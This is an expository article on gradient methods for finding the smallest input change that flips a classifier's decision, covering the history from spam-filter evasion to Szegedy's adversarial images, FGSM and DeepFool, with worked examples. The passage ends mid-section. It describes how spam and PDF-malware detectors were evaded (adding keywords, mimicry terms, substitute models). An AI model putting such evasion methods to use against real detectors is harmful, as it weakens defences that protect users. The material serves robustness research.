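# Finding the smallest change that flips a classifier's decision: gradient methods, their origins in adversarial examples, and what they show about decision boundaries

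## The problem: the shortest step across a decision boundary

A classifier assigns every possible input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a photograph "cat" or "dog", or an email "spam" or "not spam". This divides the space of inputs into regions, one for each class. Each input lies inside one region, at some distance from its edge, and the problem is to find the shortest step that takes the input across that edge. For neural network image classifiers, the step is often too small for a person to notice. Researchers compute such steps to find out how easily a classifier can be fooled, to study the shape of its regions, and to explain individual decisions.

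### Scores, margins and gradients

We can measure the distance between inputs by treating each one as a vector, or list of numbers. A greyscale image of h by w pixels is a list of hw brightness values, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1; a colour image has three times as many. A neural network computes a raw score for each class from this list, called the logit. We write z_j(x) for the logit of class j at input x. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which users read as probabilities. The softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability, and the classifier predicts that class.

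Suppose the classifier predicts class k at the input x. The margin function compares class k with its strongest rival:

g(x′) = z_k(x′) − (the largest z_j(x′) among all j other than k)

The class k stays the same while x′ moves away from x. As long as g is positive the decision stands, and once g is negative another class has won. Where g is zero, x′ lies on the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the two highest logits are equal. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, build this set from pairs of classes: the boundary between classes i and j consists of the inputs where z_i = z_j. (Where some third class scores higher than both, the tie has no effect on the prediction.)

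A boundary normally has one dimension fewer than the space around it, like a curve in a plane. According to *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026), this holds with probability 1 for a two-class network with smooth internal functions, trained by gradient descent from random starting weights. Each small colour image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set, consists of 3,072 numbers, so the boundary near it has 3,071 dimensions. Paiton and colleagues point out that flattening such a boundary onto a page distorts the distances. This is one reason to measure it in the full input space.

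The output gradient gives us a direction to search. It is the vector of partial derivatives of a logit, or of a difference of logits, with respect to the input numbers, with the network's weights held fixed. It points where the score rises fastest per unit of Euclidean length, and its length is the rate of that rise. To lower g, we step against its gradient, ∇g.

Training uses a different gradient. It adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018, lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*). The same backward pass through the network computes both gradients, so software that can train a model can also compute an edit.

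Lecture slides from the University of Oslo (2021) recommend taking the gradient of the logits rather than of the softmax probabilities. The two-class case shows why. The probability of the predicted class is p = 1/(1 + e^(−g)), and its gradient is p(1 − p)∇g. At g = 10, p(1 − p) is about 0.000045, so the gradient of p has the same direction as ∇g but is about 22,000 times shorter, and a search with steps proportional to it hardly moves.

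### The formal problem

Write d for the change to the input, and ‖d‖₂ for its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared components. For an input of n numbers, each allowed to range from 0 to 1, the problem is:

minimise ‖d‖₂
subject to g(x + d) ≤ 0
and x + d within [0, 1]ⁿ

Any d that meets both conditions is a boundary edit. The shortest is the minimum-norm edit, and its length is the boundary distance of x. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) posed this problem for deep networks, with the same range condition, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They noted that there might be more than one minimiser. An input can be equally far from two parts of the boundary, but it still has only one boundary distance.

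The condition lets g equal 0 because there would be no shortest edit if g had to be strictly negative, since from any point past the boundary one could move back slightly and still be past it. The minimum-norm edit therefore ends exactly on the boundary, where the scores are tied, and a usable edit goes slightly further.

An adversarial example is an input that has been changed slightly and deliberately, and that the model then misclassifies. Papers disagree about which class the new prediction must differ from. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) requires it to differ from the model's first prediction, as g does here. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) requires it to differ from the true class, so an input that the model already gets wrong has distance zero. Averages computed under the two conventions are comparable only if inputs that were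 misclassified before any change are left out.

A targeted edit has to reach a specified class, while an untargeted edit may reach any class other than the original. The boundary distance is the smallest of the targeted distances, since leaving the region of class k means entering some other region. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) therefore treat an untargeted search as a substitute for running a targeted search on every class and keeping the closest result. The untargeted search needs less computation but is often less accurate. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 classes, they searched only a random sample of 100 targets per image. Scionis and colleagues use targets only to steer the search, and accept any misclassification it finds.

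Much of the literature works on a neighbouring problem, the fixed-budget attack. Here one chooses a radius ε in advance and looks for any misclassified input within it, usually by making the loss as large as possible:

maximise loss(x + d) subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) treats the two problems as opposite ends of one trade-off. Pushing the loss up produces errors that the model makes with high confidence but requires a larger change, while pushing the norm down produces small changes that leave the model barely wrong. In adversarial training, a model learns from adversarial examples made against it as it trains. The fixed-budget form suits this because the trainer needs a damaging example within a set radius, which doesn't have to be the nearest one.

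The boundary distance is more informative as a measurement than the result of a fixed-budget test. A misclassified input exists within ε exactly when the boundary distance is no greater than ε, so the distance determines the answer to the fixed-budget question at every radius. The distances over a test set give the robustness curve, which plots the share of inputs still classified correctly against the size of change allowed. The curves of two models can cross, so a ranking made at one radius may reverse at another. When Scionis and colleagues changed ε from the usual benchmark value for L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 defended models moved at least five places in the ranking.

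### The exact answer for a straight boundary

In one case the problem has an exact solution that fits on a line. Let there be two classes, let g be linear, and ignore the range condition for the moment. Then the gradient is the same vector w everywhere, and

g(x + d) = g(x) + w·d

where w·d is the sum of the products of matching components. To reach the boundary, w·d has to equal −g(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·d can never exceed ‖w‖₂‖d‖₂ in absolute value, so every edit that reaches the boundary satisfies

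‖d‖₂ ≥ g(x) / ‖w‖₂

Equality holds only if d is parallel to w. The shortest edit is therefore d = −g(x)w / ‖w‖₂², which is parallel to the gradient and meets the boundary at a right angle. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) states the same result as a lemma.

Suppose an input has two coordinates and g(x + d) = 10 − 3d₁ − 4d₂. The margin at the start is 10 and the gradient is (−3, −4), which has length 5, so the distance to the boundary is 10/5 = 2. The shortest edit that reaches the boundary is −10 × (−3, −4)/25 = (1.2, 1.6), which brings the margin to zero because 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10. Changing only the second coordinate would take a step of 2.5, and changing only the first would take a step of about 3.33.

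The range condition can lengthen the smallest edit. If the second coordinate can rise by at most 1 before reaching its maximum, the first has to rise further, and the best edit becomes (2, 1), with a length of about 2.24.

The margin alone doesn't measure the distance to the boundary. Multiplying every logit by ten makes g ten times larger, but the gradient grows by the same factor and the boundary stays where it was. For the same reason, the class with the second-highest logit may not have the nearest boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give a formula for several classes. For each rival class, divide the predicted class's lead in logits by the length of the gradient of that lead, then take the smallest quotient. Suppose the lead over class B is 10 with a gradient of length 5, and the lead over class C is 12 with a gradient of length 8. Class B has a higher logit than class C, but its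 boundary is 2 away, while class C's is only 1.5 away. Their algorithm, DeepFool, is based on repeating this calculation at each new point.

### Why a deep network has no such formula

In a deep network the gradient of g varies from point to point, so the gradient at x describes g only near x. Adding a term d₁² to the example gives g(x + d) = 10 − 3d₁ − 4d₂ + d₁². The gradient at the starting point is still (−3, −4), and the formula still gives (1.2, 1.6), but g at that point is now 1.44, so the decision has not changed. Subtracting d₁² instead makes g there −1.44, so the edit flips the decision but is longer than necessary.

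Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. This makes the network piecewise linear. The formula is exact if the nearest boundary lies in the same piece as the input, but there are far too many pieces to try them all.

Small steps could deal with curvature alone, but the problem is also non-convex, which is a greater difficulty. The boundary may come near x in several places, and a search that improves its edit gradually can settle on one of them with no sign that another is nearer. Szegedy and colleagues noted that their procedure would find the exact answer if the loss were convex, but gives an approximation for neural networks.

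Exact methods exist, but only for very small networks. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports that Reluplex, one such method, can take a few hours for a single input to a network with 300 hidden neurons. The underlying obstacle is that deciding whether a ReLU network is robust within a given radius is NP-complete, so no efficient general algorithm is known, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Weng and colleagues also proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a lower bound on the distance that is within a factor of roughly the logarithm of the number of neurons of the true value. Their theorem applies to the L1 norm, defined below. Both results concern the worst case, so they do not show that the problem is hard for any particular trained network.

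A successful search gives an upper bound on the boundary distance. If d crosses the boundary, which one forward pass through the model can confirm, then the distance is at most ‖d‖₂, but a shorter edit may exist. Scionis and colleagues observe that different solvers, or the same solver with different settings, may return different distances for the same input. More queries (each a forward or backward pass) often help find shorter edits. Because the distances found are upper bounds, a robustness curve drawn from them lies on or above the true curve, and a weak search makes a model look more robust than it is.

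Published work does not always distinguish the bound from the minimum. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026), which uses boundary points to identify a stolen model, runs Carlini and Wagner's attack and calls the result the closest point at which the prediction changes, although it is only the closest one the attack found. By contrast, *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* explicitly uses adversarial examples as upper bounds.

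### Why Euclidean length

The L2 norm is one of four in common use. The table defines them and gives the smallest edit under each for the example 10 − 3d₁ − 4d₂.

| Norm | What it measures | Smallest edit | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of coordinates changed | (0, 2.5), among others | 1 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | (0, 2.5) | 2.5 |
| L2 | Euclidean length | (1.2, 1.6) | 2 |
| L∞ | largest change to any one coordinate | (1.43, 1.43) | 1.43 |

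The choice of norm changes the edit itself as well as its reported size. Minimizing the L1 norm puts the whole change in the input coordinate where the gradient is largest in magnitude, while minimizing the L∞ norm spreads it evenly across all coordinates.

Rotating the coordinate system leaves every L2 (Euclidean) distance unchanged but generally changes distances under the other three norms, which are defined in terms of individual pixels. This makes L2 well suited to studying the shape of a boundary, and it is why the shortest L2 step across a straight boundary follows the gradient. Projection is also simple, since multiplying a change of length 5 by 2/5 brings it back within a radius of 2. The smallest change under L2 still depends on how the coordinates are scaled.

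L2 distance does not measure how visible or meaningful a change is. If a 28 by 28 pixel image has alternating black and white columns, sliding the pattern sideways by one pixel changes every pixel by 1. The L2 distance is then 28, the largest that the range allows, yet a viewer would hardly notice the change. Conversely, *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that removing a few important edges can change what people perceive even when the norm of the change is small. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) concludes that closeness in such a norm may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

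Carlini and Wagner considered these norms reasonable, though imperfect, approximations to human perception. But based on experiments with human viewers, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) warned against using pixel norms to define a "small" change. It also warned against several proposed replacements, including structural similarity and distances between a deep network's internal representations. Of the 32 papers it surveyed, 27 had used pixel norms in their attacks. A fifth of those 27 assumed without evidence that the norms match perception well, and half used the norms because other papers had.

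## Where the methods came from: spam filters to the first adversarial images

Researchers began looking for the smallest change that flips a classifier's decision about ten years before they tried it on deep networks. They started with spam filters, and they measured a change by how undesirable it was to the sender rather than by its Euclidean length.

### The cheapest way past a spam filter

By 2004 spammers had learned to add innocent words to their messages and to break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, worked out what a perfectly informed spammer would do, and how a filter should respond. Their filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up a contribution from each feature of a message (such as the presence of a word) and flags the message if the total exceeds a threshold. They call the excess the gap,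 and it plays the part of the margin g. Each possible change to a feature costs the spammer something and lowers the total by a known amount. The spammer's problem is then:

minimise the total cost of the changes
subject to total reduction ≥ gap

This is the minimum-norm problem with cost in place of length. It is difficult because each change is all or nothing. Suppose the gap is 5 and the spammer can choose among three changes, which lower the total by 4, 3 and 2 at costs of 3, 2 and 2. Choosing the changes with the largest reduction per unit of cost selects the 3 and then the 4, for a total cost of 5. The 3 and the 2 close the gap exactly at a cost of 4. Such problems are NP-hard in general. Dalvi and colleagues made theirs manageable by rounding the contributions to an arbitrarily fine grid and building up the lowest-cost combination feature by feature. The spammer goes ahead only if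 the cost is lower than the gain from getting through, since a message that no longer sells the product is worthless.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that real spammers don't know the filter's parameters. Their spammer can only submit messages and see whether the filter accepts them. The spammer wants an accepted message as close as possible to the ideal sales pitch, with distance measured as a weighted sum of absolute feature differences (a weighted L1 norm). They proved that, for a linear classifier with continuous features, the spammer can get within any chosen factor 1 + ε of the minimum distance, using a number of queries that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

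The spammer starts with one rejected message and one accepted message, and changes the rejected message into the accepted one, one feature at a time. The feature whose change flips the label must have a non-zero weight. Starting from a message close to the boundary, the spammer then varies each other feature until the label flips again, which reveals that feature's weight relative to the weight of the first feature found. Finally, the spammer puts the whole change into the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, just as the smallest L1 edit of a linear function changes a single coordinate.

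With yes/no features, the guarantee weakens to a factor of 2 and holds only if all changes are weighted equally. Even deciding whether a given yes/no feature can ever affect the decision is NP-complete. Both guarantees apply only to linear classifiers.

### Directions that explain a decision

The gradient of a linear classifier is its weight vector, which is the same at every point, so an attacker who knows the weights doesn't need to recompute it at each step. According to Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* (2017), linear classifiers were widely known to be vulnerable before 2010, and some researchers hoped that nonlinear ones would be more robust. One candidate was the support vector machine (SVM) with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which scores an input by a weighted sum of its similarities to certain training examples, where similarity decreases with distance. Šrndić and Laskov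 reported in 2013 that their most aggressive attack on such a classifier worked for only 0.025% of malicious PDF files. Biggio and Roli reply that the attack suited linear classifiers, so its failure is no evidence of how well an attack designed for a curved boundary would work.

Researchers who wanted to explain classifiers had already looked for useful directions in which to change an input. In 2001, Polina Golland defined a kernel classifier's "discriminative direction" as the one that moves an input toward the other class with as little irrelevant change as possible. In 2010, David Baehrens and colleagues proposed explaining individual decisions with the gradient of the predicted class probability, because it shows which features affect a decision most. Paiton and colleagues trace modern adversarial attacks back to these two papers. The citations partly support this, since Golland's work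 inspired the first gradient attack on nonlinear classifiers, and Szegedy and colleagues cite Baehrens's paper as a way of explaining a model's decisions.

### Gradient descent against nonlinear classifiers

That first attack came from Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013; posted online in 2017). They assume a two-class detector whose score g is positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. An attacker with a malicious input x⁰ solves:

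minimise g(x)
subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

This is a fixed-budget attack. Biggio and colleagues considered stopping just past the boundary and rejected it, because the defender could undo such an edit by moving the threshold slightly. The basic search repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of g at the current point and scale it to length 1.
2. Take a step of fixed size against it.
3. If the new point is farther than d_max from x⁰, project it back onto the edge of the permitted region.
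4. Stop when the score no longer falls appreciably.

The search can fail by running into a flat region far from any training data, where g may still be positive. Training does little to shape g in such places. This matters most to an attacker who lacks access to the real detector and has trained a substitute on other data, since the two may disagree there. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards closeness to known legitimate examples x₁ to x_n:

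minimise g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − x_i)/h)

k is largest when x is close to x_i, h sets how quickly k falls with distance, and λ sets the weight of the term. The sum estimates the density of legitimate examples around x. They call this term the mimicry component. It draws the search toward regions where g is reliable and tends to be negative, but the route is less direct and may need more changes.

They illustrated the effect on MNIST, a standard set of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained a linear SVM on 100 images to distinguish 3s from 7s, and allowed the attack to change the grey levels by up to 5,000 in total, equivalent to turning about 20 pixels from black to white. Without mimicry, the altered 3 barely resembled a 7, yet the classifier reliably classified it as one. With mimicry, it looked like a mixture of the two digits.

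The more realistic test used 500 malicious and 500 legitimate PDF files. The detector counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a file's structure. Removing content can corrupt a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords, up to 50 of them. Biggio and colleagues tuned the detector so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate files. Adding between 5 and 10 keywords almost always got a malicious file past the linear SVM. The RBF version was harder to evade, but attacks on it also succeeded. An attacker who trained a substitute detector on only 100 files did nearly as well as one with full knowledge of the real detector.

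Neural networks seemed much harder to evade until the attack included mimicry. Biggio and colleagues attributed this to flat regions, where the gradient is close to zero and the search stops almost at once. Their choice of score may have contributed. For the network, g was an output squashed between 0 and 1 instead of a logit, so its gradient nearly vanishes when the network is confident, as a softmax probability's does. Scaling the gradient to length 1 keeps the steps from shrinking, but the score still hardly changes from one step to the next, which can trigger the stopping rule. The results without mimicry therefore don't show that the boundary was far away.

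In both experiments the distance was the L1 norm. The method accepts other distances, but these results do not measure Euclidean boundary distance.

### The nearest image with another label

According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues instead wanted to see which characteristics of an image a deep network had learned, so they looked for the smallest change that would alter the network's classification. They expected visible changes to the background or the object, but the changes they found were almost imperceptible.

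Their search for the shortest change r is targeted at a chosen label l. The hard condition on the label is awkward for an optimiser, so they replaced it with a penalty:

minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l)
subject to x + r within [0, 1]ⁿ

The loss is low when the network gives l a high probability. They minimised the sum with box-constrained L-BFGS, which estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients and keeps every pixel within range. The constant c sets how heavily the length of r is penalised. If c is too high, r is too short to change the label, and if c is too low, r is longer than it needs to be. They therefore used an outer line search to run the optimiser with different values of c.

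The original description is confusing on this point. Szegedy and colleagues write that they look for the minimum c that succeeds, but c multiplies the length, so lowering it allows a longer edit. The restatement by Carlini and Wagner is a better guide for implementation. They describe a search for the c that gives the adversarial example of minimum distance, and they write the length as a squared L2 norm.

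Szegedy and colleagues report distortion as the root mean square change per pixel, which for a 784-pixel MNIST image is the L2 norm divided by 28. For two sigmoid networks, each with two hidden layers, it took average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065, or L2 norms of about 1.6 and 1.8, to reduce accuracy on the training images to zero. For the most heavily regularised linear classifier it took 0.14, or about 3.9, but that classifier misclassified 20% of unaltered test images. For AlexNet, a deep network trained on ImageNet, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065. If that figure uses the same measure, a typical pixel changed by less than two of 256 brightness levels.

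Random noise was far less effective, even when it was much larger, so the direction of the change mattered more than its size. The network that misclassified every image at an average distortion of 0.058 misclassified only 5% under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, about five times as large.

The edits also transferred, meaning examples made for one network fooled others, though less often than the paper's summary suggests. Across six MNIST models, the error rate on examples made for a different model ranged from 2% to 87%, but the edits did not cause all of those errors. One linear classifier misclassified 22.7% of the examples made for another, but it had already misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered images.

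For a cleaner test, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Adversarial examples made for a network trained on the first half caused an error rate of 5.9% in a network of the same design trained on the second, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they scaled up the same changes to a distortion of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, while noise of that size caused 2.7%. So changes in the same direction could fool both networks, but the smallest change that fooled one was usually too small to cross the other's decision boundary.

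These results were surprising because they went against two expectations. The first was that a network that does well on new images would also do well on images almost identical to ones it gets right. One of the sigmoid networks had a test error of only 1.54%, yet every image could be edited so that the network misclassified it. The second was that the exact form of such an edit would be an accident of one training run, but this was hard to believe once the same edits also fooled other networks. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, adds that mistakes on altered images were of little interest until about 2013 because classifiers still made so many mistakes on ordinary ones.

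Small changes could also flip the decisions of classifiers that were not deep, although people were mainly surprised by the result for deep networks. In the same experiments, a lightly regularised linear classifier needed a distortion of 0.062, about the same as the sigmoid networks.

### A cheap example within a fixed budget

Szegedy and colleagues mixed adversarial examples into the training data and saw an improvement on MNIST, but every example required its own L-BFGS search. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, cut the cost to one gradient computation. Their fast gradient sign method fixes a budget ε for each pixel and treats the training loss as linear around x. A change d then raises the loss by d·∇loss. If no component of d may exceed ε in size, the largest increase comes from moving every component by the full ε in the direction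 that raises the loss:

d = ε sign(∇loss)

The step is optimal under the L∞ norm if the loss really is linear, but it is usually not the shortest in L2, because the sign function discards the relative sizes of the gradient's components. For a linear two-class margin with gradient w, the sign step that just reaches the boundary is longer than the minimum-norm edit by a factor of

√n ‖w‖₂ / ‖w‖₁

In the earlier example with gradient (−3, −4), the factor is only 1.01. It can be as large as √n, which is 28 for an MNIST image, if one pixel accounts for almost all of the gradient.

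With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the method produced a 99.9% error rate in a linear softmax classifier and 89.4% in a maxout network, a type of piecewise linear network. The maxout network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. Changing every pixel by 0.25 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 7, more than four times the average that Szegedy and colleagues reported for their sigmoid networks. The networks differ, so this isn't a direct comparison of the methods, but it shows that the fast method isn't designed to find the smallest change.

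That hardly matters for training. Training the maxout network on such examples reduced its error on new ones from 89.4% to 17.9%. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the network with the same one-step method, so the lower error doesn't establish that the boundary had moved away by a corresponding amount.

The fast method helped to divide later work into minimum-norm searches and fixed-budget attacks. Both kinds already existed in 2013:

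| Work | What the search optimises | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues | lowest total cost | the filter accepts the message |
| Lowd and Meek | lowest weighted L1 cost | the filter accepts the message, known only from queries |
| Biggio and colleagues | lowest score g, with or without mimicry | distance at most d_max |
| Szegedy and colleagues | shortest edit, through a penalty | the network assigns the target label |
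| Goodfellow and colleagues | highest linearised loss | no pixel changes by more than ε |

Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be as small as possible. Minimal edits show how sensitive a classifier is, they argue, but a real attacker would make the largest change allowed to get a confident error. Goodfellow later described the contest in which attackers must stay within a fixed radius of the original image as a toy game, useful for basic research but irrelevant to most practical security. In his view, the radius ensures that the altered image keeps its original label, so researchers can score the classifier without asking a person to label every image. It need not be small enough to hide the change. Neither argument counts against using minimum-norm edits to locate a decision boundary.

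### Who came first

Who discovered adversarial examples first depends on what counts as the discovery. Biggio and Roli date the study of attacks on machine learning to 2004, with the work on spam, and call 2014 a mistaken starting date. They also claim the first adversarial examples against nonlinear classifiers on MNIST and the first demonstration of transfer, though only between classifiers of the same type trained on different data. Goodfellow, who co-authored Szegedy's paper, describes the two groups' gradient attacks as concurrent. He accepts that Biggio's paper appeared earlier in 2013, while Szegedy's came out late that year, but says that Yoshua Bengio mentioned Szegedy's work in a 2012 email. He also says that he coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write Szegedy's paper.

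Each account comes from a participant, but they agree that this was a parallel discovery, which Biggio and Roli say started from different premises. The reference lists are consistent with this, since neither Szegedy and colleagues nor Goodfellow and colleagues cite any of the work on spam or malware. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) criticizes later researchers on deep networks for also seeming unaware of that work. The 2012 email is better evidence that the discoveries were independent than of which came first, because it doesn't establish which results existed by then.

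Dalvi and colleagues published the earliest of these minimum-cost formulations. Biggio and colleagues published a gradient attack on nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks, before Szegedy and colleagues introduced the search for the shortest L2 edit to a deep network's input. According to Biggio and Roli, deep-learning researchers later rediscovered the combination of repeated gradient steps and projection that Biggio's group had used in 2013.

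## Repeatedly projecting onto a straight-line approximation of the boundary

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced in 2015, is designed to find edits as short as those from the L-BFGS search, using an amount of computation closer to that of the fast gradient sign method. It approximates the classifier as linear around the current point, takes the shortest step that would reach the boundary if the classifier were linear, and repeats from the new point.

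### The algorithm

With two classes, DeepFool needs only the margin g and its gradient. It starts at x₀ = x and repeats

r_i = −g(x_i) ∇g(x_i) / ‖∇g(x_i)‖₂²
x_{i+1} = x_i + r_i

until the predicted class changes. Each step is the shortest edit for a straight boundary, computed from the gradient at the current point. The edit is the sum of the steps.

With more classes, every rival class has its own approximate boundary. If k is the original class, DeepFool computes for each rival j:

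lead_j = z_k(x_i) − z_j(x_i)
w_j = ∇z_k(x_i) − ∇z_j(x_i)
distance_j = lead_j / ‖w_j‖₂

The method picks the rival l with the smallest distance and takes the step r_i = −lead_l w_l / ‖w_l‖₂². The closest rival can change between steps, so the search may start toward one class and end in another.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that the two-class version is Newton's method applied to the equation g = 0 with many unknowns. This explains its speed. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, a step of length s leaves a margin of at most βs²/2, so once the steps are short, each is much shorter than the last. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, use this bound to prove that the steps converge to a point on the boundary if the boundary is close enough and the gradient never becomes too small. They do not prove that this point is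 the nearest one.

In the earlier example g = 10 − 3d₁ − 4d₂ + d₁², the first step leaves a margin of 1.44 and the second lowers it to 0.0028. The margin stays slightly above zero however many steps follow, so the class never changes. DeepFool therefore multiplies the final edit by 1.02 to push the input over the boundary. An implementation has to apply this factor inside the loop when it checks the class, or the loop may never end.

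Each step requires one forward pass and the gradient of every logit, or ten gradients for a ten-class classifier and a thousand for ImageNet. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three steps were usually enough to flip the decision.

Some descriptions apply these formulas to probabilities instead of logits. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) defines the classifier's outputs as softmax values before stating the DeepFool step, and the pseudocode in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) also takes class probabilities. Following these descriptions literally gives the wrong step length. For two classes with logit difference g, the probabilities differ by tanh(g/2), and dividing that by the length of its gradient gives sinh(g)/‖∇g‖₂ instead of g/‖∇g‖₂. At g = 10, the step is about 1,100 times too long.

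### The original experiments

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested DeepFool on six networks. They divided the L2 norm of each edit by the L2 norm of the image and averaged the result over the test set (the validation set for ImageNet). The table gives this average, with the time per image in brackets.

| Dataset and network | DeepFool | L-BFGS | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.20 (110 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) | 1.0 (20 ms) |
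| MNIST, fully connected | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) | 0.39 (10 ms) |
| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) | 0.12 (180 ms) |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) | 0.13 (50 ms) |
| ImageNet, CaffeNet | 0.0027 (510 ms) | not reported | 0.035 (50 ms) |
| ImageNet, GoogLeNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | not reported | 0.047 (80 ms) |

DeepFool found slightly shorter edits than L-BFGS and ran at least 30 times faster. The ImageNet times were measured on a graphics card and the others on a 2015 laptop. On GoogLeNet, an edit about one five-hundredth the length of the image changed the class.

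The comparison with the fast gradient sign method is less fair. That method used a single ε for the whole dataset, the smallest one that fooled the network on 90% of images, so most images were changed more than necessary. Its step also suits the L∞ norm rather than L2. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured both methods in L∞ on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the fast gradient sign method's changes were about two to three times as large as DeepFool's, compared with about four to five times in L2.

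Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also trained the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more epochs on the edited images. Training on DeepFool's edits increased the average distance to the boundary by about 50% on the MNIST networks and 40% on Network in Network, while training on the fast method's edits sometimes reduced it. DeepFool supplied both the training examples and the measurements, so these gains are not independent evidence. In another test, measuring robustness with the fast method exaggerated the benefit of such training and missed an initial loss of robustness. The researchers concluded that an imprecise search can give a false picture of how robust a network is, and later tests showed that DeepFool's own search can do the same.

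### A curved boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that DeepFool is greedy and might not find the shortest edit. An example with two input coordinates, here called x and y, shows what can go wrong. Let

g(x, y) = 4 − x² − 4y²

and start from (0.5, 0.5), ignoring any limits on the range. The boundary is an ellipse around the origin, 4 wide and 2 high. At the start g is 2.75 and its gradient is (−1, −4), which has length √17, or about 4.12. The first step is therefore

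2.75 × (1, 4) / 17 = (0.162, 0.647)

with a length of 0.667. It ends at (0.662, 1.147), where g is −1.70. The class has changed, so DeepFool stops after one step. The standard overshoot then lengthens the edit to 0.680, although it is already well past the boundary.

The step goes too far because g falls faster and faster on the way to the boundary, while the straight-line approximation assumes a constant rate. A line search corrects this by looking for the boundary along the line between the start and end of the edit. After a change of t(1, 4), the margin is 2.75 − 17t − 65t², which is zero at t = 0.113, so the corrected edit has length 0.466.

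The nearest boundary point is (0.568, 0.959), at a distance of 0.464. Almost all of DeepFool's excess length here comes from going past the boundary rather than from going in the wrong direction.

When the boundary curves the other way, the direction of the edit can matter more. In the earlier example 10 − 3d₁ − 4d₂ + d₁², DeepFool converges to the edit (1.25, 1.95), which has a length of 2.32. This edit ends on the boundary, so a line search cannot shorten it, but the shortest edit is (0.76, 2.07), with a length of 2.21. DeepFool's first step moved too far in d₁, and each later step started where the previous one ended, with no correction back toward the original input.

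### The parallel-gradient condition

A minimum-norm edit has to be parallel to the gradient at the point where it ends. If it weren't, part of the edit would run along the boundary, and we could shorten the edit by sliding its endpoint back along the boundary. Written as an equation, for a smooth boundary and no active range limits,

d = −λ ∇g(x + d), for some λ > 0

This gradient is taken at the endpoint, which is unknown until the search is over. DeepFool's first step is parallel to the gradient at the starting point, and the two gradients point the same way only if the direction does not change between the two points. In the ellipse example, the nearest point has a gradient of (−1.14, −7.67) and the edit is (0.068, 0.459). In both, the first component is 0.148 times the second. After the line search, this ratio is 0.25 for DeepFool's edit and 0.161 for the gradient where it ends, which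 puts them about 5 degrees apart.

The shortest edit must meet this condition, but a longer edit can meet it too. For example, the edit to (0.816, −0.913), on the far side of the ellipse, is also parallel to the gradient at its endpoint. It is shorter than any edit to a neighbouring boundary point, but its length is 1.45, about three times the minimum.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured how far DeepFool's edits depart from the condition on CIFAR-10, using the cosine of the angle between each edit and the gradient at its endpoint. The cosine is 1 when the two are parallel. It averaged 0.89 on a small LeNet, but only 0.14 on ResNet-18 and 0.21 on a wide residual network, WRN-28-10. A cosine of 0.14 corresponds to an angle of about 82 degrees, so the edit is almost at right angles to the gradient it should be parallel to. They also gradually shortened DeepFool's edits on ResNet-18 and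 found that most still flipped the decision until they were about 10% shorter, which means DeepFool was also going too far past the boundary.

Even so, some studies use the length of DeepFool's edit as the boundary distance. Mickisch and colleagues describe this length as an upper bound on the distance, but treat it as equal to the distance in their measurements. If DeepFool found no edit, they added Gaussian noise to the image and tried again.

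### SuperDeepFool: realigning the edit

SuperDeepFool adds a step that turns the edit toward the gradient at its endpoint:

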